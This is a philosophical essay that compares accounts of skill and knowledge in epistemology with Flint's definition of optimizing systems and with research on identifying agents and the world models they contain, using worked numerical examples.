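Neither Beddor and Pavese nor Flint compares skill with optimization, but one formula can express both ideas. List the variations that count, which are the different ways an attempt or a process might go. Give each variation a weight w, so that the weights add up to 1, and a score s, which is 1 if the variation ends in the target and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted share of variations that end in the target is then

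R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

For skill, the variations are the close situations in which the person makes a similar attempt, and success is achieving her aim, such as hitting a target or forming a true belief. For an optimizing system, the variations are the possible starting configurations and any later perturbations, and success is reaching the target set.

Suppose that the expert archer would hit the bullseye in 90 of 100 equally weighted variations and the novice in 5.

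| Case | R | Share required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert archer | 0.90 | High enough for archery | Skilled |
| Novice archer | 0.05 | High enough for archery | Not skilled |
| Home-run hitter | 0.08 | Perhaps 0.08 | Skilled |
| Belief that one ticket in a million has lost | 0.999999 | 1 | Not knowledge |

The lottery belief falls short of knowledge and the home-run hitter counts as skilled, even though the belief's R is more than twelve times his. The novice's R is only slightly below the hitter's. So we can't decide any of these cases from R without a threshold, and Beddor and Pavese set very different thresholds for different purposes. They can still say that the ticket holder's belief is extremely skilful but isn't knowledge.

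R also depends on how the worlds are weighted. Beddor and Pavese mostly speak of counting worlds, but they admit that a proportion may not be well defined if there are infinitely many. They suggest sorting the worlds into a finite number of groups and perhaps weighting each group by its objective probability. If an archer hits 95 percent of the time in calm weather and 20 percent of the time in a strong wind, her R is 0.875 when calm weather has nine-tenths of the weight and 0.575 when it has half.

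Probabilities also cause a problem when R is 1, because an exception can have a probability of 0. Without its stopping rule, and with both roots as targets, Flint's square-root program succeeds from every starting number between −15.87 and 15.87 except 0. If we weight ranges of starting numbers by their length, R is still exactly 1, because a single point has no length. Similarly, a belief could have an R of 1 and be false in the actual world. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Beddor and Pavese need to require success in every relevant world, not just an R of 1.

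A bigger difference is that, to judge a person's skill, we first decide which situations count and then see how often she succeeds in them, whereas Flint's basin of attraction already contains only the configurations from which the system tends to reach its target. Within the basin, R is therefore at or near 1 for every optimizing system, and these systems differ in the size of their basins. To make the two comparable, we have to choose the starting points without looking at where they lead, and then ask how much of that set the basin covers. The square-root program's basin covers about 22 percent of the numbers between −100 and 100, measured by length, but less than 2 percent of all the numbers the computer can store.

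The formula also omits Flint's requirement that the target set be small. A rock that stays wherever we put it has an R of 1 if every position is in the target set. To exclude the rock, we have to compare R with the share of variations that would have ended in the target anyway. Philosophers of skill need this comparison too. Turri suggests in *Unreliable Knowledge* that an ability must raise a person's chance of success above what luck alone would give her. Researchers who measure cursor movements subtract a baseline for a similar reason. Beddor and Pavese's definition has no such clause, so taken literally it counts almost everyone as extremely skilled at hitting the ground with an arrow.

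### Correcting an arrow and shooting another

Beddor and Pavese vary the attempt, whereas Flint also allows interference while it is under way. An expert archer's shot does well on the first test and badly on the second. If the target had been farther away, she would have aimed higher. But nothing corrects the arrow's course once it has left the bow, so a push in flight makes it miss, though we don't consider her less skilled for that.

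Flint makes a similar distinction among computer programs. In *The ground of optimization*, he says a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system. Such a network might be right about nearly every photograph, so it could have a very high R across attempts without ever correcting a mistake. The reviewer who called Flint's perturbation clause redundant could reply that an arrow blown off course is just a configuration outside the basin. That is correct, and the archer's basin includes many places where she might stand but very few positions for an arrow in flight.

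There are also systems that converge without any skill, such as the ball that rolls downhill in Flint's valley. Beddor and Pavese can exclude the ball because their definition applies only to performances that have an aim, and the ball has none. But their definition then depends heavily on the aim, which they take as given. Without it, the formula also counts dispositions that aren't skills. For example, a fragile vase that would break in 99 of 100 drops has an R of 0.99.

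Repetition can also produce convergence. If the novice has a 5 percent chance with each shot and can shoot up to a hundred arrows, she has a 99.4 percent chance of hitting the bullseye at least once, while the expert with a single arrow has a 90 percent chance. If the target set contains every configuration with an arrow in the bullseye, the novice is the more dependable system. She also copes better with gusts, since each gust spoils only one of her arrows. Limiting the number of shots restores the expert's advantage. With two arrows each, the novice succeeds about 10 percent of the time and the expert 99 percent. Flint considers a time limit because sealed systems run down, but he would need a strict one to distinguish skill from persistence.

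### What a tendency doesn't settle

R describes a set of variations, and the actual run is only one of them. If the expert hits the bullseye in still air one day and after two cancelling gusts the next, her skill is the same on both days. An R of 0.90 for shooting in normal conditions does not show that her skill explains the first hit but not the second.

The same thing can happen to an optimizing system. Suppose a hardware fault changes the square-root program's estimate to 30, from which it would diverge to infinity. Before the next step, a second fault changes the estimate to 1.41421, and the program finishes there with almost no further correction. The program tends to reach the square root of two, and it has reached it, but mostly because of the second fault. Flint can truly say that this is an optimizing system, but he has no term for the difference between this success and an ordinary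 one. In Sosa's vocabulary, a tendency to converge is like adroitness, not aptness.

Beddor and Pavese think they can do without aptness by choosing the variations according to the conditions of the run. They call a performance "normically" skilful if it would succeed often enough in worlds where conditions are normal for the task, and "broadly" skilful if it would succeed often enough in worlds where conditions are at least as normal as they actually are. On a calm day the two sets of worlds are the same. On a day with freak gusts, the second set also includes worlds with gusts just as strange.

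| Shot | Hits | Normically skilful | Broadly skilful | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gust blows it off course | No | Yes | No | No |
| A second gust blows it back | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Archie hits the only target without a force field | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The shot that meets two gusts isn't broadly skilful, because there are equally normal worlds in which the second gust doesn't come, or comes at a slightly different angle, and the arrow misses. Beddor and Pavese apply the same distinction to belief, suggesting that a belief is justified if it is normically skilful and is knowledge if it is broadly skilful to the highest degree. Smith's belief about the coins would then be justified but not knowledge.

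Broad skilfulness and aptness disagree only in Archie's row. If his task is shooting at targets in general, Beddor and Pavese regard his hit as the practical counterpart of a Gettier case. Sosa would say that Archie hit the target through skill, and this seems right. Archie lacked security, which is a fact about the other shots he might have taken.

Beddor and Pavese accept that the two notions differ, and they explain why no list of possible situations could determine what happened because of what. Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates exist in exactly the same possible worlds, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. Beddor and Pavese conclude that aptness is coherent but unnecessary, an "idle wheel", since safety already gives the right answers about Gettier cases, lotteries and Temp. That conclusion depends on those answers being right, and the answers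 depend on which situations are normal.

### Normal conditions

The appeal to normal conditions comes from the literature on dispositions. The simplest account of fragility is that a fragile thing would break if someone dropped it. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, reject this account and more refined versions of it. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* states their alternative as the view that something is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain conditions if and only if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold.

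Two of their examples show why they need proportions. A sturdy concrete block with one weak corner will shatter if it lands on that corner with exactly the right angle and force. A crystal glass breaks in every kind of fall except one. The glass is fragile and the block isn't, even though each would break in some falls and survive others.

Vetter adds the example of a plate that has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the usual reading of "would", the plate would break in a given kind of fall only if it breaks in all the closest worlds where that fall happens. Because it survives in some of them, no kind of fall counts towards its fragility, although it is obviously fragile. She recommends counting complete possible situations, in each of which the plate either breaks or doesn't. The formula for R does this and gives the plate 0.99.

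How a thing behaves in nearby situations can also mislead us about what it is like. Suppose that a sorcerer dislikes a concrete block and, whenever anyone drops it, will turn the ground to diamond and make the ground rush up to meet the block. The block would shatter in all the nearby worlds, but it isn't fragile. Manley and Wasserman answer that the relevant cases include more distant worlds with no sorcerer. Beddor and Pavese likewise argue that the basketball player whose shots are steered by an angel lacks skill, because he misses in the many worlds without an angel.

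Beddor and Pavese then have to say which conditions count as normal. They suggest that conditions are normal when we would consider them fair for attempting and judging the task, such as good light and no outside interference. Normal conditions can't be the most favourable ones, since those would include help from an angel. They can't be the most common ones either, because if angels helped most athletes, we still wouldn't credit the athletes with skill. Beddor and Pavese doubt that anyone can define fairness precisely without going in a circle, but they think people show a grasp of it when they organize competitions. Someone who shoots well only in a gale is skilled at shooting in gales, because a gale is normal for that task.

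This gives the following verdicts:

- Temp doesn't know the temperature. A world with the same broken thermometer and no hidden helper is more normal than his, and there he is usually wrong.
- The lottery player doesn't know that her ticket has lost, because a world in which it wins is just as normal.
- Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. He is already among the façades, and conditions would be no stranger if he had glanced at one of them.
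- Russell does know the time. If his enemy had tampered with the clock, conditions would have been less normal than they are, so those worlds don't count.

Bogardus's Smith, who reads a clock that a decaying isotope could freeze at any moment, also knows the time, for the same reason that Russell does. The account also separates two cases that Neta and Rohrbaugh thought no safety condition could separate. Beth counts flashes on a screen in an experiment in which she could easily have been given a drug that impairs counting. Hugo takes a bottle of pure water from a refrigerator where every other bottle contains an undetectable toxin, and he believes that he is drinking pure water. Most people would say that Beth knows and Hugo doesn't. Beddor and Pavese agree, because the drug would have interfered with how Beth forms her belief, while picking up another bottle would have been no more abnormal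 than picking up this one.

These are the verdicts most philosophers want, and it is a real achievement to get them from a single rule. But the judgements about normality seem to be chosen to fit the verdicts. Henry's façades and Russell's enemy both threaten a good belief without affecting it, and to treat them differently we have to be told that the façades are part of the setting while the enemy's interference would be an intrusion. Beddor and Pavese suggest that people disagree about Henry because they rank the worlds differently. This may well explain the disagreement, but it gives us no way to settle it. They also concede that their account doesn't obviously handle the cases of the Halloween party and the masked bank robbers.

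The case of Temp is less secure than it looks. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *La problemática de la epistemología anti-suerte*, argues that everything supposedly wrong with Temp's way of forming beliefs also occurs in ordinary knowledge. All abilities depend on suitable surroundings, and testimony depends on somebody else's thinking. The direction of fit is also reversed when we learn of an effect from its cause, as we often do, for example when we infer from water's temperature that it is boiling.

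An oven's dial sets its temperature, and a cook who reads the dial knows how hot the oven is. If the helper and the thermostat were a standard part of the room, Temp would be in much the same position as the cook. Beddor and Pavese can accept this, since on their view Temp lacks knowledge because the helper is abnormal. But then whether Temp knows the temperature depends on what we expect rooms to contain.

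### The generality problem and the choice of basin

We have to decide what counts as a similar attempt, as well as which surroundings to consider. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this issue, which they called the generality problem, as an objection to theories that explain justification by the reliability of the process that produces a belief. Each actual process happens once, but it belongs to many broad and narrow types that can differ in reliability.

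Wajnerman Paz illustrates the problem with a person who believes her reliable lawyer in a society where most lawyers are unreliable. We could describe her process as believing her lawyer or as believing a lawyer. If her lawyer is right 95 percent of the time and lawyers in general 30 percent, then R is 0.95 on the first description and 0.30 on the second. Safety avoids the problem only if we ignore how she formed her belief, but its defenders have to consider that in order to exclude lucky guesses.

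One solution ties the type to the evidence that the person actually used. William Alston's ties it to the psychological function at work, which may accept several kinds of evidence. Wajnerman Paz compares the two using the example of a man with excellent hearing and poor sight, who believes there is a dog nearby when he either hears barking or sees something dog-shaped. Today he hears barking. His belief is safe if the method is believing on the evidence of a bark, but unsafe if the method is the whole function, since he could easily have relied on his poor sight instead.

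Sanford Goldberg's example of Sammy, a New York Yankees fan, makes the choice more pressing. When the Yankees win, Sammy believes it because he has read a reliable report in the newspaper. When they lose, he can't bear it and believes they won anyway. This morning they have won, and a stranger asks him for the result. Goldberg thinks Sammy is reliable on such a morning. Wajnerman Paz replies that nobody who knew about Sammy's condition would ask him, and concludes that the evidence actually used isn't enough to determine the method.

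If the Yankees win 60 percent of their games, Sammy's record is perfect when we count only the mornings after a win and 60 percent when we count every morning. Goldberg's description of the method in effect draws a basin around the successes and leaves the failures outside. Flint draws his basins this way by definition. The ball in the valley has a good record because the basin doesn't include a cube, which would stay put on a gentle slope. Flint notes only that the system isn't robust to a change of shape. This is harmless as long as we report how large the basin is compared with some set we chose beforehand. But we then have to defend the choice of that set, just as an epistemologist has to defend a description of the method.

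The target raises the same question. In 1979 Pietro Mennea ran 200 metres in 19.72 seconds, a world record that stood for many years. He would have failed to match it in nearly all close worlds, so Beddor and Pavese's definition seems to imply that he ran without skill. They answer that whether his performance was skilful depends on how it is described. Running 200 metres in 19.72 seconds was not a skilful performance, but running it in under 19.80 was, and so was running it faster than most athletes of the day.

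This is sensible about Mennea, who was plainly a superb runner, but widening the target would make nearly anyone count as skilled. A novice who hits the bullseye by luck has also landed an arrow somewhere in the field, which she would do almost every time. Beddor and Pavese therefore require the description to be "sufficiently competitive", so we must know which standards matter for running before we can use the formula to judge whether Mennea met them. Flint's billiard balls raised the same problem.

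The parallel is close, but Flint's task is easier because he can correctly report several basins and target sets for one system. An epistemologist who wants to say whether Sammy knows the score, by contrast, has to give one answer.

### How high a share is enough

People who agree about the variations could still disagree about the threshold. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, offer Beddor and Pavese two possible thresholds and argue that both are wrong.

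If knowledge requires success in every situation at least as normal as the actual one, people know much less than they think. Most of us are good at remembering what we had for breakfast, but we occasionally get it wrong in ordinary conditions. Because someone might answer that a memory lapse must have an abnormal cause, Bogardus and Perrin turn to standardized tests, for which we have a firm idea of fair conditions. A good candidate knows many of the answers but still sometimes makes mistakes under those conditions, just as professional basketball players sometimes miss shots.

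If the threshold is lowered to success in most situations, some lucky successes count as knowledge. Suppose that some people, acting out of character, put drops in your eyes that blur your vision and then press you to read an eye chart. You guess, and you happen to be right. In most situations at least as normal as this one, nobody gives you eye drops and you read the chart easily. R is therefore high, and the relaxed account wrongly implies that you know what the chart says.

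Beddor and Pavese could answer either case by redescribing the method. Perhaps the candidate uses one method when she recalls an answer clearly and another when she half remembers it. Perhaps reading a chart with blurred eyes isn't similar enough to reading it with clear ones. Both replies are plausible, but they bring back the generality problem. The eye drops case also revives the question that aptness was meant to answer, since you have the ability to read eye charts and got this one right, but not through that ability.

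Bogardus and Perrin propose a condition on the actual run, that a person knows something when she believes it because it is true. More exactly, the truth of the belief must play a crucial part in explaining why she holds it. To test for this, they adapt a procedure that Michael Strevens devised for scientific explanation. They remove parts of the explanation until removing anything more would make it fail, then check whether the truth of the belief is still there. Smith believes that it is 8:22 because it is 8:22, whatever might have happened with the isotope. The ticket holder bases her belief that she has lost on the odds, which would have been the same if she had won.

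The proposal works well for beliefs, but it is harder to apply to arrows. An archer's arrow lands where it does partly because the target is there, even when two gusts cancel out. If the target had stood a metre to the left, she would have aimed a metre to the left and the same gusts would have brought the arrow there. Yet Sosa denies that the hit is apt in this case. Either he is wrong about the arrow, as Greene's tunnel might suggest, or believing something because it is true is different from hitting a target through skill.

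Turri thinks both thresholds are too high. Epistemologists who say that knowledge must come from a reliable ability usually mean one that gives true beliefs considerably more than half the time. Turri replies that many achievements come from abilities that usually fail. Ted Williams, whom he considers the best hitter in baseball history, got a hit about four times in ten at his best. Alexander Ovechkin, the leading scorer in the National Hockey League from 2005 to 2010, scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots, about one in eight, and many of those goals were surely achievements. Since knowledge is an intellectual achievement, Turri expects that it too can come from an unreliable ability, unless someone can show why knowledge should be an exception.

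Beddor and Pavese agree with Turri about home runs but think knowledge requires much more reliable success. Both views treat knowledge as success through skill, so the idea of skill can't decide between them. The lottery case supports Beddor and Pavese, since it suggests that people deny knowledge even when error is extremely improbable. But Turri points out that the reliability requirement he rejects doesn't explain the lottery case either, because a belief that is right 999,999 times in a million is about as reliable as a belief can be.

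His second argument concerns inference to the best explanation. Suppose that, for some data, one hypothesis is correct in 49 percent of the possible cases and each of 51 rivals is correct in 1 percent. The leading hypothesis is by far the best explanation, and Turri thinks that someone who accepts it can know it if it is true, although the method is wrong slightly more often than it is right. His example is the television doctor Gregory House, who typically makes two or three wrong diagnoses before the correct one. Turri says that House knows the diagnosis once he gets it right, and that millions of viewers find nothing odd in this.

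Viewers' judgment that House knows is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of Turri's own examples, House proposes that a patient has had a stroke, a colleague scoffs, and a scan then reveals a clot. By the time viewers are sure that House was right, they have independent evidence from the scan. They can then easily conclude that he already knew when he spoke, though the scan shows only that he was right.

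House is also a good example of convergence. Each failed treatment gives him new evidence, and he corrects his diagnosis until he finds the disease. One objector to Turri says that House's method is almost perfectly reliable, since he nearly always solves the case. Turri answers that most of House's attempts still fail. Both are right, because R is close to 1 if a variation is a whole case and well below a half if it is a single diagnosis. House tells his team, "I'm almost always eventually right", and adds that they can't know when "eventually" is. Similarly, anyone who watches a converging system without knowing its target can't tell when it has reached it.

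Turri proposes replacing reliability with trustworthiness. Suppose there are a hundred possible diagnoses, so a guess has a 1 percent chance of being correct. It makes sense to trust a doctor who is right 30 percent of the time if nobody else reaches even 15 percent. On this view, an ability is judged by how far it exceeds chance and the available alternatives. This is closer to Flint's comparison of the target set with the basin than to a fixed threshold, though Flint doesn't consider what other systems could do.

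But trustworthiness seems too weak a condition for knowledge. One of Turri's critics imagines someone with inside information that a certain ticket in a biased lottery has a 30 percent chance of winning, who correctly guesses that it will win. Her information makes her far more likely to be right than chance would, and perhaps more likely than anyone else, yet she surely doesn't know that the ticket will win. Turri replies that he never meant his proposal to solve the lottery problem, which he thinks needs other resources. The case therefore still counts against trustworthiness as a sufficient condition for knowledge, but not as a necessary one. *Abilism Ascendant?* (2022), a reply in *Principia* to his wider campaign, argues that Turri has not made the case for preferring abilities to reliable processes.

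Turri admits that he can't say how far below a half an ability's reliability can fall before it stops giving knowledge, and notes that reliabilists have never said how far above a half it must be. He thinks neither omission matters much, which may be fair for a general theory of skill. The missing cut-offs matter more to someone using R to decide a particular case, because the same number can be more than enough for one purpose and too low for another, as in the examples of the home-run hitter and the lottery player.

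## Which part of a system earns the credit

Anyone who credits a success to skill has to say whose skill it was. Sosa requires a competence to be based in the person who gets the credit. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* has no such requirement, because it applies to whole systems. He deliberately avoids picking out an engine, agent or mind that does the optimizing.

Pritchard's basketball player, whose wild shots a guardian angel steers into the basket, shows what this leaves out. Flint doesn't discuss the example, but the player and the angel together fit Flint's definition of an optimizing system. The basin of attraction includes every throw the player might make from anywhere on the court, and the target set contains the configurations in which the ball has gone through the basket. If somebody knocks the ball sideways in flight, the angel brings it back. Nothing corrects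 an expert's ball after she releases it, so the player and the angel are a more robust optimizing system than an expert playing alone, even though only the expert has skill.

### The planet and its star

Flint thinks that we often can't say which part of a system does the optimizing. His main example is Filan's liver, without which Filan couldn't earn a living. Flint treats the person and the economy around them as one system. Its basin contains the configurations with a healthy person who wants to make money, and its target set contains those in which the person's bank balance is high. This is an optimizing system because the person can get past many obstacles. Flint says that we can't single out the liver, or in general any other part, as the one that optimizes.

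He compares this with asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion. These questions assume that one part alone must be responsible. He recommends asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

Flint makes the same point about a tree. He argues against treating its DNA as the engine and the rest of the tree as what the DNA optimizes. Every cell has its own copy, so changing a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell, or without the roots and leaves that supply it.

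Filan replied in the essay's discussion that his question does have an answer. He thinks a liver is an optimizer, since it reliably performs its tasks in the body, but does not optimize its owner's income. Once we specify the target, the question seems much less confused than the one about orbiting. The angel case is even clearer, because the ball still goes in if anyone else throws it, but the player nearly always misses without the angel. Flint claims only that such questions need not have answers, so this one can have an easy answer without contradicting him.

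### Engines and targets

Two of Flint's graded measures, duality and retargetability, recover some of what he gives up. A system has high duality if, unlike a tree, it divides clearly into an optimizer and the thing it works on. His example is a robot that moves a vase. The robot can cope if we move the vase, but cutting one of its wires may stop it.

This gives a sensible answer for the basketball player. Changes to his throw make no difference to the result, while small changes to the angel could ruin it, so he belongs with the ball, among the things the angel works on. Temp, whose hidden helper adjusts the room to match a broken thermometer, is harder to place. The system fails if the helper falls asleep, but also if Temp misreads the display, because the helper matches the room to the reading and not to what Temp thinks it says. Looking for the fragile part therefore picks out both Temp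 and the helper.

Fragility isn't a reliable sign of an engine. One reader of Flint's essay imagined a well-built AI that keeps working when a server fails or a hard drive corrupts its data. This AI is hard to break, but it is still the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality is a poor measure of whether a system contains something like an AI.

Another reader suggested a measure from information theory of how well a part's present state predicts its next state, beyond what its surroundings already predict. A robot scores highly, while no single part of a tree does. But a rock's present state also predicts its next state well, so the measure seems better at finding separate objects than at finding optimizers.

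Flint judges a system's retargetability by whether a microscopic change could give it a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change would send a ball to a different place in its valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may lead towards a concept similar to that of an agent.

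Morris, the visitor to Chicago, earns some credit if we judge by retargetability. If he had wanted to find a museum instead of the Sears Tower, the resident would have directed him there, so a small change in Morris gives the pair a new target. But a taxi passenger can also change the car's destination, and we don't credit her with the driving. Choosing a target is a different contribution from being able to reach it, and virtue epistemologists care about the ability.

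### Adding an object to an environment

A reader of Flint's essay proposed a way to describe one object's contribution without giving up the whole-system view. A task consists of an environment and a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it turns the environment into an optimizing system for that target set. We can judge the object's performance by how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it withstands perturbations. An object has more general intelligence if it solves more tasks, and more varied ones, and solves them better.

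Suppose the player alone scores with 5 percent of his throws. Adding the angel, who steers the ball, raises this to 100 percent, so she solves the task. But the angel alone scores no baskets, since she has no throws to steer. Adding the player raises the rate from 0 to 100 percent, so he solves it too. Their contributions are 95 and 100 percentage points, although there are only 100 to share.

The standard way to divide such gains in game theory is the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over the possible orders of arrival. The player adds 5 points if he comes first and 100 if he comes second, for an average of 52.5. The angel averages 47.5. The player has no skill but gets more than half the credit because he is needed.

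We could instead compare the player with a substitute. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes measuring an agent against a reference agent in the same environment, possibly one that does nothing. The angel's companion gets credit for every basket when compared with a player who never throws, but he gets none, which seems right, when compared with one who throws at random. So the comparison can give the correct answer, but only after we have decided that throwing the ball is not part of the skill in question.

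The reader who proposed the test also noticed that it counts too many things as optimizing AI systems. An accounting program and a person together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, since the person will find and fix mistakes, but it would be odd to say the program optimizes the accounts. The reader suggested requiring the system to be robust to changes in any human behaviour in the environment. The program fails this requirement because the accounts will be wrong if the person stops entering the figures.

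This requirement also excludes the liver, which can't make anyone rich if they stop wanting to work. But it is so strict that no AI system people can switch off would pass, because a person who unplugs a machine has changed their behaviour. It also excludes Morris. He knows the way when an honest resident gives him directions, but he would end up somewhere else if every resident started giving wrong ones.

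Flint's own amendment was that the object should solve the task in a reasonably broad range of environments. Morris would manage in most cities, because most people give honest directions, while the basketball player would fail in most gyms. This separates the two cases correctly, but it does so by leaving out cities full of liars and gyms full of angels. Beddor and Pavese reach their verdicts in the same way, by relying on what counts as normal.

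### Adapting for a reason

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues also object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They doubt that retargetability can identify the agent, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes where the system is likely to end up. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

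Their example of something "accidentally optimal" is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The definition also handles the liver and Filan's income correctly, since the liver would go on making the same proteins if good health stopped helping people to earn money.

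The worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips on ice and goes the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's best choice is to go right, which gives it the following chances.

| What happens when the mouse goes right | Probability | Gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|
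| It keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right | 0.675 | Yes |
| It slips left and the cheese is on the right | 0.225 | No |
| It keeps its footing and the cheese is on the left | 0.075 | No |
| It slips left and the cheese is on the left | 0.025 | Yes |

If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse had the chance to learn this, it would start going left. The chance to learn is essential because we can't find out why the mouse has its rule by moving the cheese for one round after it has settled on that rule.

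Kenton and colleagues also test what the mouse's goal is. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice had no effects at all, it would stop adjusting to anything. They turn these tests into a procedure that identifies the decisions in a system, the goals behind them, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. They prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can set up any relationship between the variables and let the agents learn about it.

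Suppose the basketball player throws at random. If somebody moved the basket, he would carry on as before, while the angel would steer the ball to the new place. The procedure therefore identifies the angel as the agent, as we'd expect. But if he is a bad player who would turn to face the new basket, he adapts too. He and the angel then share a goal, and the procedure treats agents that share a goal as one. The researchers demonstrate this failure with a person and a robot assistant that both act to satisfy the person's preferences. This is unfortunate for our purposes, since a helper often has the same goal as the person being helped.

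The procedure's result also depends on which variables we list. If a list leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Someone who didn't know about the angel would find that the ball's path adapts to the basket's position and conclude that the ball was choosing where to go.

Morris fits the framework better. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward each action will bring and an actor that follows the critic's advice. When they include all the variables, they find two agents. The critic's estimates respond directly to how actions affect the world, while the actor's choices respond only to the estimates. In a model with fewer variables, the two parts form a single agent.

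Morris resembles the actor if he just wants to follow the resident's advice. If the tower stood somewhere else, the resident's answer would change, and Morris would change course only because of the answer. This explains better than any measure of salience why the resident gets the credit for the location and Morris gets the credit for listening. The coarser model matches Sosa's idea that the competence belongs partly to each of them. But if Morris and the resident both want him to reach the tower, they share a goal and the procedure merges them again.

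The definition is stricter than Sosa's notion of competence in one respect. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of a program that stops learning after its training. On Sosa's account, a thermostat can perform well without being able to redesign itself. A chess program that can't adapt to a change in the rules still wins ordinary games through its own ability.

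The definition also applies to a system's policy, not to a particular success. The mouse has a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and 0.025 of that comes from cases where it slips away from the likelier square and finds the cheese by luck. These cases make up one success in 28 and have the same structure as the shot that meets two gusts. The definition counts the mouse as an agent on every run, even though only some of its successes are apt.

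### What success across many situations requires

Two members of that team, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, later asked what a system must contain to adapt so well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which things influence which, and how strongly, so it predicts what will happen if somebody interferes.

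The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. As a simplified example, suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and we want to work out what she thinks the ordinary chance of rain is. We tell her that a machine will make it rain with some probability and otherwise leave the weather alone. If she starts taking the umbrella when the machine's probability passes 0.375, she must think the ordinary chance of rain is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By combining many such interventions and seeing where the best decision changes, we can recover the whole network of causes that affect the outcome.

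The result's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that matter for the outcome, as taking an umbrella doesn't influence the rain, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The result also applies to agents that are told what has changed, which makes it stronger, since adapting without being told is harder.

If the agent makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions determine the causal model exactly, except in a few finely balanced environments. If it does slightly worse, the model recovered from its decisions has errors roughly proportional to its shortfall and may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions. The researchers conclude that nobody can control a system robustly without understanding it, in the sense of having learned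 a causal model of it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. To treat them well without trial and error, she must know how that earlier treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. In Flint's terms, they ask what a retargetable system must contain. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and these probabilities make up the world model. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list.

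The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.11. For an event with a probability of 0.01, it is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability. So the agent need not have learned much about rare events.

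The method is to offer the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can raise its left hand and then try to make the door open at most k times in ten presses, or raise its right hand and try for more than k. If the true probability is 0.3, the door has a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. A competent agent therefore raises its right hand when k is 2 and its left when k is 3, and we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.3.

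The result depends on agents planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of its next action. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

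Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, says that two assumptions weaken this result, because real environments are often only partly visible and many agents choose partly at random. He removes both and shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required. For agents that choose at random, his result requires a failure rate below one half. That is the limit for choices like the one about the door because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which hand to raise, and does its best after that, always has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever it believes about the door.

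Researchers use "world model" to mean several things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". In the 2025 theorem, having a world model means only that the probabilities can be calculated from the agent's policy. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent got that policy. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table, filled in by chance, that listed the right action for every goal and history, although nobody would say the table had learned anything.

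### Is a world model an ability?

These theorems seem to offer the inner basis for success that Sosa wanted. They also give the right result in the angel case. When the angel steers every throw into the basket, all throws are equally good, however the court changes. The best decision then doesn't depend on the environment, so Richens and Everitt's second assumption fails, and the player's perfect record is no evidence that he has a model of anything.

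The result changes if we count the angel as part of the agent. The pair must then choose how to steer, so the assumption can hold, and if they succeed under enough changes, the theorem implies that they have a causal model. The model is presumably in the angel's head, but the theorem doesn't show that. It applies to whatever agent we have already separated from its environment, so we can't use it to decide where the boundary between them should be.

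Temp fails the test for a better reason. If somebody holds the room's temperature constant so that the helper can't change it, the thermometer still gives random readings, and Temp, who believes whatever it shows, is usually wrong. His success therefore doesn't survive the changes that Richens and Everitt consider. But someone who reads a working thermometer knows the temperature, even though she might also be wrong if it broke without her noticing. So knowledge requires far less than success under every such change.

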